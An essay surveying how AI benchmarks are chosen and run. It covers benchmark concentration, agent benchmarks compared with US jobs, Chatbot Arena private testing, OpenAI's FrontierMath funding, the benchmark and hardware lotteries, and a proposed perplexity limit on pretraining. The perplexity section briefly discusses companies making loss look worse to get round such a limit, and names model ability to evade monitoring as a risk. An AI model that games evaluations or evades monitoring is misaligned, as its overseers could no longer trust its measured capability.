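Newer but rougher data suggest that concentration has continued in language model research. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) scored benchmarks by citations and GitHub stars and divided the credit among the authors' institutions. The United States, China and Britain produced 83% of the benchmarks. The three leading institutions held nearly half of the credit, and the researchers found no clear trend over time.

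Some of these numbers are inconsistent. The researchers give the leading institution 31% of the credit, but they report a Herfindahl index, the sum of every institution's squared share, of 0.042. A 31% share would add 0.096 on its own. The Gini coefficient is 0.89 in one part of the paper and 0.675 in another. The researchers also used a language model to infer each author's institution from the title and year of the author's paper. They describe their results as indicative, which seems fair.

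*Harder Than the Task* (2026) found 6,181 papers whose main contribution was a new benchmark, dataset or environment for evaluation, but only 166 benchmarks that at least two of five leading AI companies had reported. Two prominent public indices, run by Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, together tracked 106 benchmarks in October 2026. Some benchmarks on these lists are popular because they are good tests, but most new benchmarks never reach the lists.

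### Tests of AI agents and the work people do

Counting papers cannot show whether a field uses the right tasks, because that depends on the purpose. One stated purpose of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, is to help people with their jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to the US labour market.

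They used O\*NET, a government database that describes the work done in 1,016 occupations, along with official figures on employment and pay. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches until new batches stopped adding new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks. They then gave GPT-5 each task description and the list of job categories, and asked it to pick every category that fit. It found at least one valid category for 91.2% of the tasks. People who checked a sample agreed with its choices about 90% of the time.

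Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. One would not expect many agent benchmarks about roofing, so the researchers also estimated how much of each job family's work takes place on a computer. Three families stood out as highly digital but almost absent from the benchmarks:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
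|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each job by the skill's importance. They rarely tested interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

The method could exaggerate the gap because some tasks are ambiguous. Building a music recommendation system, for instance, could count as media work or as computing, and a reader who focuses on the programming will choose computing. The method could also understate the gap, because the study counts tasks without considering how often people use them. SWE-bench, which the leading companies reported for years, contributed 300 tasks to the sample, the same number as many benchmarks that few developers mention.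 A count weighted by use might well tilt even further towards programming.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by convenience. Benchmark makers favour work with clear written instructions and results that a computer can check. Programming has both, while a manager's goals are often vague and may take months to play out. SWE-bench fits this explanation, since its automatic tests were a large part of its appeal. But Wang and colleagues inferred the motive from the tasks and did not ask the benchmark makers, who are mostly programmers and may also have chosen the work they know best.

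An obvious reply is that programming is useful in almost every job. An agent that writes good code can analyse a company's accounts or search thousands of contracts. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that general programming tests miss what is particular to other fields. Their own results suggest that skills carry over unevenly. Agents did best on self-contained mental work and on producing output, and had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others, even on simpler tasks. (Different benchmarks tested different agents, so this comparison is loose.)

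A ranking based on programming tasks can mislead if the best model for programming is not also the best for legal or managerial work. Scores in different subjects tend to rise together, so a programming score is a reasonable guide to overall ability, but a much weaker guide to which of two similar models a law firm should buy. Wang and colleagues could not determine whether the best model differs by field, because they could compare models fairly only on a few coding-focused benchmarks, where Claude models had an advantage over GPT models on tasks of medium complexity. The shortage of benchmarks in other fields makes its own effect on rankings hard to measure.

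### Companies with a stake in the ranking

Convenience and habit can explain much of how researchers choose tasks, without anyone trying to gain an advantage. But companies now help to write, fund and run the benchmarks that rank their products. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies made 23 of the 24 most often tested systems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, covers 453 papers. Academics alone wrote 230 of them, industry researchers alone wrote 33, and the two groups together wrote 186, so nearly half had at least one author from industry.

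*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that investors direct funds towards high-scoring companies, and that evaluators can have a conflict of interest when they work for the companies they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about private leaderboards such as Scale AI's.

A motive to favor a particular ranking does not show that the ranking is distorted. That takes evidence that the ranking would have been different without the interested party's influence. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that GPT-5.2 came first on FrontierScience, a science benchmark written by its own developer, OpenAI. OpenAI had a motive to write questions that suited its model, but GPT-5.2 might have won on anybody's questions, and we cannot tell from the result alone whether OpenAI's influence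 changed the ranking. Company-made tests can also be broad. In Wang and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GDPval covered the most job categories of any benchmark (47.8%, compared with 13.0% for SWE-bench).

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that began in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

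In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests. They found that Meta had 27 unnamed variants on the Arena in the months before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The companies could publish the score of the variant they preferred and drop the rest. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing models privately during the same period.

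Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which roughly matches the margins of error on the Arena. A single entry's score will be correct on average, but the highest of ten identical entries will average about 15 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high.

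Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores can benefit from noise alone. LMArena's stronger argument is that the advantage fades, because people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes correct a lucky initial score. It estimates a remaining gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. If the variants really differ in quality, testing also helps a company find its best model, which LMArena considers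 part of a benchmark's purpose.

The researchers' simulation implied a much larger gain, but its estimate isn't reliable. The paper puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for only ten in another. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose themselves.

The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it, Google 19.2%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9%. Most of that gap comes from how each side defines "open". Singh and colleagues put models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, in a separate category with 29.7% of the data, which together with the fully open-source models comes to 38.6%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever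 made them, to give visitors a better experience.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from the Arena. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. This shows that a company could use Arena data to tune a model to do well on the Arena, but not that any company did. LMArena also notes that ArenaHard involves no human votes.

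The critics also had a stake, since several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed their own model less often than commercial rivals. These interests do not prove that the study's findings or Meta's score were wrong.

The clearest distortion involved Meta's Llama 4, whose original Arena score belonged to a different model from the one developers could download. In April 2025 the Arena announced that the model Meta had entered was customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Arena said it would add the downloadable version and tighten its rules.

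After the study appeared, LMArena promised to label a company's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. This addresses lucky scores but keeps the scores that companies don't publish secret. Willison had criticised LMArena's first reply for ignoring this secrecy, since the unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how well a company is doing.

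These cases show that companies' interests affected scores on a benchmark that was already standard. They are weaker evidence that such interests decide which benchmarks become standard. Singh and colleagues say the Arena rose largely because multiple-choice tests failed to reflect how people use chatbots.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI helped fund the creation of the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 advanced mathematics problems. It also received the solutions, except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because the contract required the company's permission to name it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. In *FrontierMath was funded by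 OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

OpenAI had a motive and an opportunity to gain an unfair advantage, and the hidden problems allow a rough test of whether it did. If its models had learned the answers, they should do better on the problems that came with solutions. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark, and OpenAI had 28 of its 48 problems. The figures for the three models come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

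| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (best of two runs) | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have. The pattern was reversed on the easier tiers, but only 53 of those problems had hidden solutions, and Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The hidden Tier 4 problems may also be easier, and comparing other companies' models on the same two groups would help to check that.

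Ordinary errors in the problems may have mattered more than the funding. All of these scores come from the original version of the benchmark, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI separately published scores for its own models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI took no part in those runs, and that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different subset of problems.

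The funding had a more obvious effect on the choice of tasks. A typical problem in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark takes a specialist several hours to solve, and Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. Advanced mathematics therefore has a demanding private benchmark partly because an AI developer wanted one. Nobody seems to have counted the proposed benchmarks in other subjects that never found a sponsor.

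## How standard tasks favour some methods over others

When a task never becomes a standard benchmark, the methods that would have done well on it lose a chance to attract attention. Researchers use scores both to rank finished methods and to decide what to work on next, so a field's choice of tasks can affect how good its methods become. Dehghani and colleagues argue that standard tasks steer researchers towards methods that suit those tasks. This is the hardest part of their argument to test because it concerns research that was never done.

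### How a good score becomes a head start

In their account, one class of models does well on the accepted tasks and gains recognition. More researchers then adapt it to other problems and look for better settings, which raises its scores further. They also share code and trained weights, the numbers a network has learned. Many groups cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so most papers that build on the Vision Transformer, an image model, start from the weights its makers released and copy their setup. Several language papers have done the same with BERT. The improved method then becomes the baseline that new methods have to beat.

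Suppose an established method would score 70 on the standard benchmark without tuning, but years of tuning have raised its score to 75. A new method that scores 72 without tuning ranks below it, although the new method is 2 points better when neither is tuned. If tuning also added 5 points to the new method's score, it would rank higher, at 77 to 75.

Such a head start need not last. Suppose the first year of tuning adds 2.5 points and each later year adds half as much as the year before, so that the total gain approaches 5. The established method has almost nothing left to gain, and the newcomer catches up quickly:

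| Years spent tuning the newcomer | Newcomer | Established method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 76.8 | 75.0 |

But someone would have to spend most of two years on the lower-scoring method, and might struggle to publish anything about it in the meantime. The work could also fail. If tuning could add only 2 points to the newcomer, it would stop at 74 and the field would have been right to ignore it. The published scores of 75 and 72 don't show whether tuning would put the newcomer ahead.

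This can happen without anyone behaving badly. A researcher who wants good results this year is probably right to start from the method that scores 75, and Dehghani and colleagues accept that building on recognised models is a valid way to make progress. They compare model development to an optimisation problem in which benchmarks influence both the starting point and the measure of success. Such a search can end on a fairly good solution and miss a better one.

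### Tricks that accumulate on a benchmark

Dehghani and colleagues call benchmarks "stateful" because the difficulty for a newcomer depends on the results and tricks earlier entrants accumulated. Later teams therefore face stronger competition than the first teams, which competed with simple baselines.

One of the methods known as the "standard GLUE tricks" concerns RTE, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, while MultiNLI, a nearly identical task in GLUE, has about 393,000. Researchers found they had to train a model on MultiNLI first to get strong results on RTE, and also on STS, in which a model judges how similar two sentences are. This soon became common practice. Top entries on the leaderboard used other, very specific steps in both pretraining and the final training on each task.

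A new model trained without the known tricks will compare badly with models that use them, even if its design is better. Almost any model can train on MultiNLI first, so adopting this trick mainly takes some effort. Other tricks work only with certain designs. A better way to adjust attention layers, for example, is useless to a network without attention. Dehghani and colleagues say that a method's ability to use existing tricks is a matter of luck, but they do not measure how many points the GLUE tricks are worth or how many of them other designs could use, which would show how large the disadvantage is.

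Repeated submissions to a benchmark also reveal information about its test answers. If a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, random guesses will score close to 50% but rarely exactly 50%. Someone could submit 100 sets of random guesses, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote. The result would score about 53%, although nobody had learned anything about the task. With *i* submissions and *N* questions, the gain over 50% grows roughly in proportion to √(*i*/*N*).

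Dehghani and colleagues mention that some entrants have deliberately used a test set more often than others to gain an edge, linking to a June 2015 announcement by ImageNet's organisers. But they also cite a study of Kaggle contests that found no significant harm from repeated use of test sets in classification tasks, and they note that new test sets for old benchmarks have given similar results. The tricks are probably a bigger obstacle for newcomers than information leaked from test sets.

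### Model types and the conditions that suit them

Dotan and Milli explain the rise of neural networks with a feedback loop that involves more than scores. They sort methods into model types, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines. Researchers who commit to one type tend to choose problems it handles badly and try to improve it there. For example, neural networks have been weak at causal and logical reasoning, and many researchers have worked on improving them instead of switching to types that were already good at it.

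Researchers build tools for the type of method they use. Google and Facebook developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, which make neural networks much easier to write but help other types of method much less. As data and computing power become more plentiful, testing with large amounts of both starts to seem normal.

Dotan and Milli suggest that AlexNet's win in the ImageNet contest in September 2012, usually credited with the rise of neural networks, was so influential because of ImageNet's size. They point out that a team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had already won four computer vision contests with neural networks in the previous 16 months, with far less effect. In 2010 PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest, had 20 categories and 19,737 images, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images. AlexNet's success persuaded many researchers that larger datasets would bring further progress,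 and its makers wrote that their results would improve with faster processors and more data.

The computing power behind leading results doubled about every two years until 2012, and about every three and a half months after that. Dotan and Milli conclude that any comparison of model types depends on which type the evaluator prefers.

Neural networks may still have won fairly. Researchers may have spent more on computing because it kept producing better results, and people who use a photo search engine care about its accuracy, not the data behind it. Dotan and Milli argue, however, that accuracy regardless of the data and computing used is only one possible measure of progress. People who worry about privacy, energy use or the power of large companies might reasonably choose another. Reporting each method's score at several amounts of data could settle much of this. A hospital with 500 scans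 and a company with a billion photographs could then each see which method works best for them.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a similar loop by analogy with intelligence tests. A school system might use a test to place some children in classes with fewer resources. Those children then do worse on later tests, which seems to confirm the original result. They argue that benchmarks can likewise discourage work on a type of model, which then does badly on later benchmarks because nobody has improved it.

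Their example is Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty as probabilities and update them as data arrive. Nobody knows how well these models would do if researchers had worked on them as much as on neural networks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that tasks may also influence what kind of neural network people build. Image models rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and this does not lower their scores on popular tests of object recognition.

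The analogy is limited because a child cannot easily make up lost years of school, while a neglected method does not get worse and researchers can return to it at any time. They returned to neural networks, although it took a decade or more.

### Long Range Arena and the value of pretraining

The best evidence about the loop comes from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark that put the most popular design at a disadvantage. It tests how well models handle long inputs. In one task, a model reads a film review letter by letter. In another, it recognises an object from a picture laid out as a single line of pixels. Researchers normally trained each model on the labelled examples alone, without pretraining.

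Transformers did badly under this procedure. A new family called state-space models, which update a running summary as they read the input instead of comparing every part with every other, did much better. Papers on these and other new designs cited the Transformer's poor scores as a main reason for developing alternatives.

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, changed only the training procedure. They hid parts of each input, such as half of the pixels in an image, and trained the model to fill them in. They then trained it on the labels as usual. They used only the benchmark's own training data for both steps, so no model had an advantage from extra data. The table compares a Transformer with S4, a leading state-space model, by average accuracy on the six main tasks:

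| | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.28 | 86.21 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 |
| S4's lead | 11.81 | 0.54 |

The pretrained Transformer beat both versions of S4 on three of the six tasks. Extra training time does not explain the gain, because the models trained from scratch had already stopped improving, and pretraining still helped when both procedures used the same amount of computation.

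In another experiment, Amos and colleagues pretrained the original benchmark's smaller Transformer, which raised its average score by about 28 points, from 53.7 to about 81.5. The best and worst designs had been only 7.5 points apart in the original comparison, at least among the eight of eleven whose scores Amos and colleagues reprint. Researchers had been reading a lot into differences that were small compared with the effect of their shared training procedure. Amos and colleagues did not pretrain the other seven designs, so the ranking might or might not hold if all eight were pretrained.

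The training procedure, not the choice of tasks, held the Transformer back. Training from scratch was sensible because pretraining on a huge collection of text is expensive and makes it hard to separate the quality of the design from the quality of the data. But training from scratch favoured designs with a built-in tendency to remember distant information, which other models could have learned from data through pretraining.

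The benchmark steered research towards state-space models for a reason that turned out to be partly an artefact, but the research was still useful. On the longest task, with inputs of 65,536 pixels, the Transformer needed too many computing resources to run at all, while a pretrained S4 reached 87% accuracy. MEGA, which adds a simple state-space component to a Transformer, had the highest average on the main tasks, at 88.2, without pretraining. Meanwhile, Transformers had become the dominant design for language, which shows that a method can succeed despite an unfavourable benchmark.

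### Forecasting with simple models

Forecasting researchers neglected a method much simpler than the popular one. They published a series of Transformers for predicting electricity use, road traffic, weather and other quantities far ahead, each scoring better than the last. In 2022 Ailing Zeng and colleagues tried a model with a single linear layer, which predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. It did better than the leading Transformers on nine standard datasets, often by a wide margin.

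Earlier papers had mostly compared the Transformers with methods that predict one step and feed that prediction into the next, so errors build up. The Transformers predicted the whole period at once, and Zeng and colleagues argued that much of their apparent advantage came from this. Later in 2022, another group released a Transformer that reads the data in blocks, and it regained the lead overall. But a larger comparison by Brigato and colleagues found that small changes to the setup or metric can reorder the newest models.

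The linear model won on the same datasets that had made the Transformers look good, so the datasets cannot have held it back; researchers had simply not tested it. This looks like a problem of fashion and weak baselines more than of task selection. The datasets may even have helped the linear model, because electricity use and traffic follow daily and weekly cycles that a weighted sum can capture well.

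### Two comebacks for neural networks

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, neural networks seemed weaker on benchmarks than support vector machines, which separate categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the field shifted its attention in response, a choice they call "locally rational but ultimately misleading". Three of the best-known neural network researchers later said that most of computer vision had largely abandoned the method until 2012.

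The benchmarks of the time were small, and support vector machines often do better than neural networks when data are scarce. A much larger benchmark in 2000 might have favoured neural networks, but few people could have trained one on a million images with the computers available. Better training methods, more data and graphics processors all had to come first. The benchmarks probably ranked the methods correctly for the time, but researchers were wrong if they took the scores as a forecast of later performance.

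Statistical translation is a similar case. These systems used large collections of translated text to learn which phrases tend to correspond. Researchers usually judged them by BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Teams tuned their systems directly to raise BLEU, so a neural system introduced in 2014 had to compete with years of work on improving that score.

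That year Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le reported a neural system that scored 34.8 on a standard English-to-French translation test. An ordinary statistical system scored 33.3, and the best published result was 37.0. The neural system's position was much like that of the invented newcomer, which beat an untuned rival but lost to a tuned one. Yet researchers took the result seriously, and neural systems soon overtook the best statistical ones on the same kind of test.

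Lotfi and colleagues believe the head start of statistical systems delayed the change. This seems plausible for the years just before 2014 but less so for 1997, because neural systems then lacked data and computing power, which a different test would not have supplied.

Reviewers have also sometimes accepted a method without a winning score. Lotfi and colleagues describe the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim that its images were better than those from existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. This single case doesn't show how many similar papers reviewers turned down.

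### A dispute over perplexity

The choice of a standard measure also matters in a current dispute about how to slow down AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI companies should use perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as their shared measure of progress.

A language model's pretraining teaches it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take a text of *N* tokens that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each correct token:

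log-perplexity = −(sum of ln *p* over all tokens) / *N*.

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, tested on code from its own software. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

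Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's own figures. He also listed three drawbacks of a limit based on pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity). One is that loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but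 scores lower on capability, at 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Another drawback is that companies could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch tricks that crude, but not necessarily subtler ones.

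Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining would steer companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways that people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网, evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, then use all those improvements at once when the limit rose.

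Companies that want to top a ranking work on whatever raises the score, while companies under a limit work on whatever the limit leaves out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much companies could gain outside pretraining. Among reasoning models with publicly available weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%) as it did at the frontier of such models. If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

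That estimate comes from a period without limits. Under a limit, more money and talent would go into reinforcement learning, which might speed up progress there. Progress might also slow if reinforcement learning depends on better pretraining to keep improving. Larsen and colleagues consider it unclear which would happen, but think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any person. They still support a limit because a partial slowdown would provide more time and companies could add other restrictions later.

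Perplexity per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.65. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, as long as everyone used the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide.

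Pachocki and Kaplan are closer than their dispute suggests. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a problem with his proposal, and Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss, along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But an index of overall capability combines the results of many benchmarks, so somebody still has to choose the tasks. Perplexity avoids part of that problem because it covers whatever the test text contains, though OpenAI still made a selection when it chose its own code.

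### What would count as a test

These histories show what happened to the method that attracted the work, but not what the same work would have done for its rival. They are also a biased sample, because people tend to tell stories about neglected methods that later succeeded. People rarely write about methods that deserved to fail on the benchmarks, and they don't find out about good methods that nobody went back to. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often benchmarks mislead a field.

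Some parts of the loop are easy to test. To find out whether a method lost because its rival had a head start, researchers can give both the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, and report the scores at several budget sizes. If the newer method wins at equal budgets, the head start explains the published result. If it loses at every size, the result needs another explanation. Amos and colleagues did something similar with training procedures. Researchers can also change the tasks while treating the methods equally, as Tay and colleagues did with convolutional networks and Transformers.

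Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note that correcting for tuning and computing power would not account for the far greater number of hours people have spent thinking about neural networks. They argue that science alone cannot decide whether to judge models as they are now or as they would be after equal development. The right choice depends largely on who is comparing the models. A company that needs a translation system this year should compare finished systems, while a funder planning the next ten years has more reason to care about what a neglected method could become.

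It is hard to test whether benchmarks steer research. One could count the papers on each type of method before and after a field adopts a standard benchmark, and compare the change with that in a similar field that did not adopt one. But fields often adopt a benchmark because their interests have already shifted, as happened with attention and GLUE. The best tests would be cases where an outsider imposed the tasks, as DARPA did in speech recognition. A perplexity limit would be another such case, if companies published how they divided their spending between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

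The most direct test would be a funding experiment. A funder could collect proposals to develop methods that currently score below the standard baselines, choose half at random and pay for several years of work on them. Everyone would agree beforehand on the tasks and on the score that counts as catching up. If many of the funded methods caught up and few of the others did, that would be strong evidence that the head starts of established methods hold back good alternatives. If almost none of the funded methods caught up, the benchmarks had probably been ranking methods fairly well.

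## The hardware lottery compared with the benchmark lottery

A benchmark only ranks methods that researchers have the computing power to run. If a method is too slow to train fully on their computers, nobody finds out how well it would score, whichever tasks the field has chosen. Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*, a year before *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) appeared. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than other ideas. *The Benchmark Lottery* mentions this as one reason a method can look superior, then concentrates on benchmarks.

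According to Hooker, a new method needs a good design, a fast enough machine and workable programming tools, and it can fail if any one of them is missing. For decades researchers had little influence over the machines and used whatever was on sale, because general-purpose processors got faster so steadily that a specialised chip would soon have lost its advantage. A new chip also typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. Progress in general-purpose processors has since slowed, and chip makers have turned to chips specialised for the operations neural networks use most. Hooker argues that these chips speed up mainstream research and make unusual ideas more expensive to try.

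### Neural networks before graphics cards

By 1989 researchers had most of the parts of a modern image-recognition network, including a layered design that detects patterns in small patches of a picture and backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Most of the field still ignored deep networks until about 2012, and Hooker blames the delay mainly on the computers of the time.

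Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications, and a machine can calculate each of the million entries in the answer separately. CPUs, the ordinary processors of the time, worked largely in sequence and fetched data through a single narrow channel, so networks with many layers were impractical to train.

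Some researchers argued in the 1980s that neural networks needed machines that do many calculations at once. A few such machines appeared, but most, including the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the logic-based programs that dominated AI. Chips made for neural networks did not last, because they had no consumer market and each new version was expensive. The field's main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were also good at logic but awkward for neural networks.

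The solution was the graphics processor, or GPU, a chip made for video games that does many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on GPUs. Hooker compares two projects to show the difference. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

There is good evidence that unsuitable hardware held neural networks back, but GPUs were not enough by themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group was training networks on GPUs by 2010, but most of the field took notice only after AlexNet's result on ImageNet.

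### Capsule networks on modern chips

Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for recognising images. Ordinary image networks are poor at tracking how the parts of an object fit together and at recognising rotated objects. Capsule networks are meant to fix this with a step called routing by agreement, in which the agreement between predictions from groups of units determines where the network sends information.

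This step does not fit the software that makes modern chips fast. A chip runs each operation with a kernel, a small program that engineers write for that operation and that type of chip. Good kernels are hard to write, so engineers optimize a small set of common ones. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, describes their attempt to run capsule networks, which use operations that those kernels don't cover.

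Tools that write new kernels automatically were of limited help to Barham and Isard. In a test on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. On a capsule operation, one tool did beat a hand-written kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full program needs many kernels. The best option was to rebuild the operation from standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. The same operations ran reasonably well on CPUs.

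They also explain that the problem persists because kernel writers have little reason to support features that no programming language offers, and adding features to a language is painful when no kernel supports them.

The case shows that an unusual design can be very expensive to test, but it does not establish that capsule networks would have beaten ordinary ones, and Hooker takes no position on that. If capsule networks had been much better on small problems, some company would probably have paid for the kernels. The hardware lottery is a bigger threat to methods whose advantage is modest at first or only appears at large scale.

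### What it cost to change chips in 2023

In *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), Hooker and four colleagues later measured what is lost by leaving the usual hardware. They tested PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three popular libraries of ready-made functions for machine learning. From each library, they took the 20 most-used functions, then ranked the rest by use and picked five at random from each tenth. After exclusions, this left about 65 functions per library. They then ran each function's own tests on a GPU and on a TPU, Google's specialised chip for neural networks.

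| Library | Functions that failed at least one test on the GPU | Functions that failed at least one test on the TPU | Functions that were slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

More than 80% of the PyTorch functions took over ten times as long on the TPU, and one sorting function went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds. Popular functions were no more reliable, since 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU.

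The failures are more worrying than the slowdowns because a function that fails is a problem however long the program runs, while a delay may matter less in a longer program. Mince and colleagues point out that they ran simple functions that finish quickly, while real training runs for hours or weeks. If most of a 0.9-second delay came from preparing the function for the chip, and a program then used the function a million times, the delay would add less than a thousandth of a millisecond per use.

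JAX did well on both chips, and 92% of its functions were faster on the TPU. Its developers had TPUs in mind from the start, while PyTorch's TPU support came later as a separate library. PyTorch's problems were therefore mostly due to missing or unsuitable software rather than a weakness of the TPU. These results are for library versions from 2022 and 2023, and changing chips has become easier since.

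### Kernels written by AI

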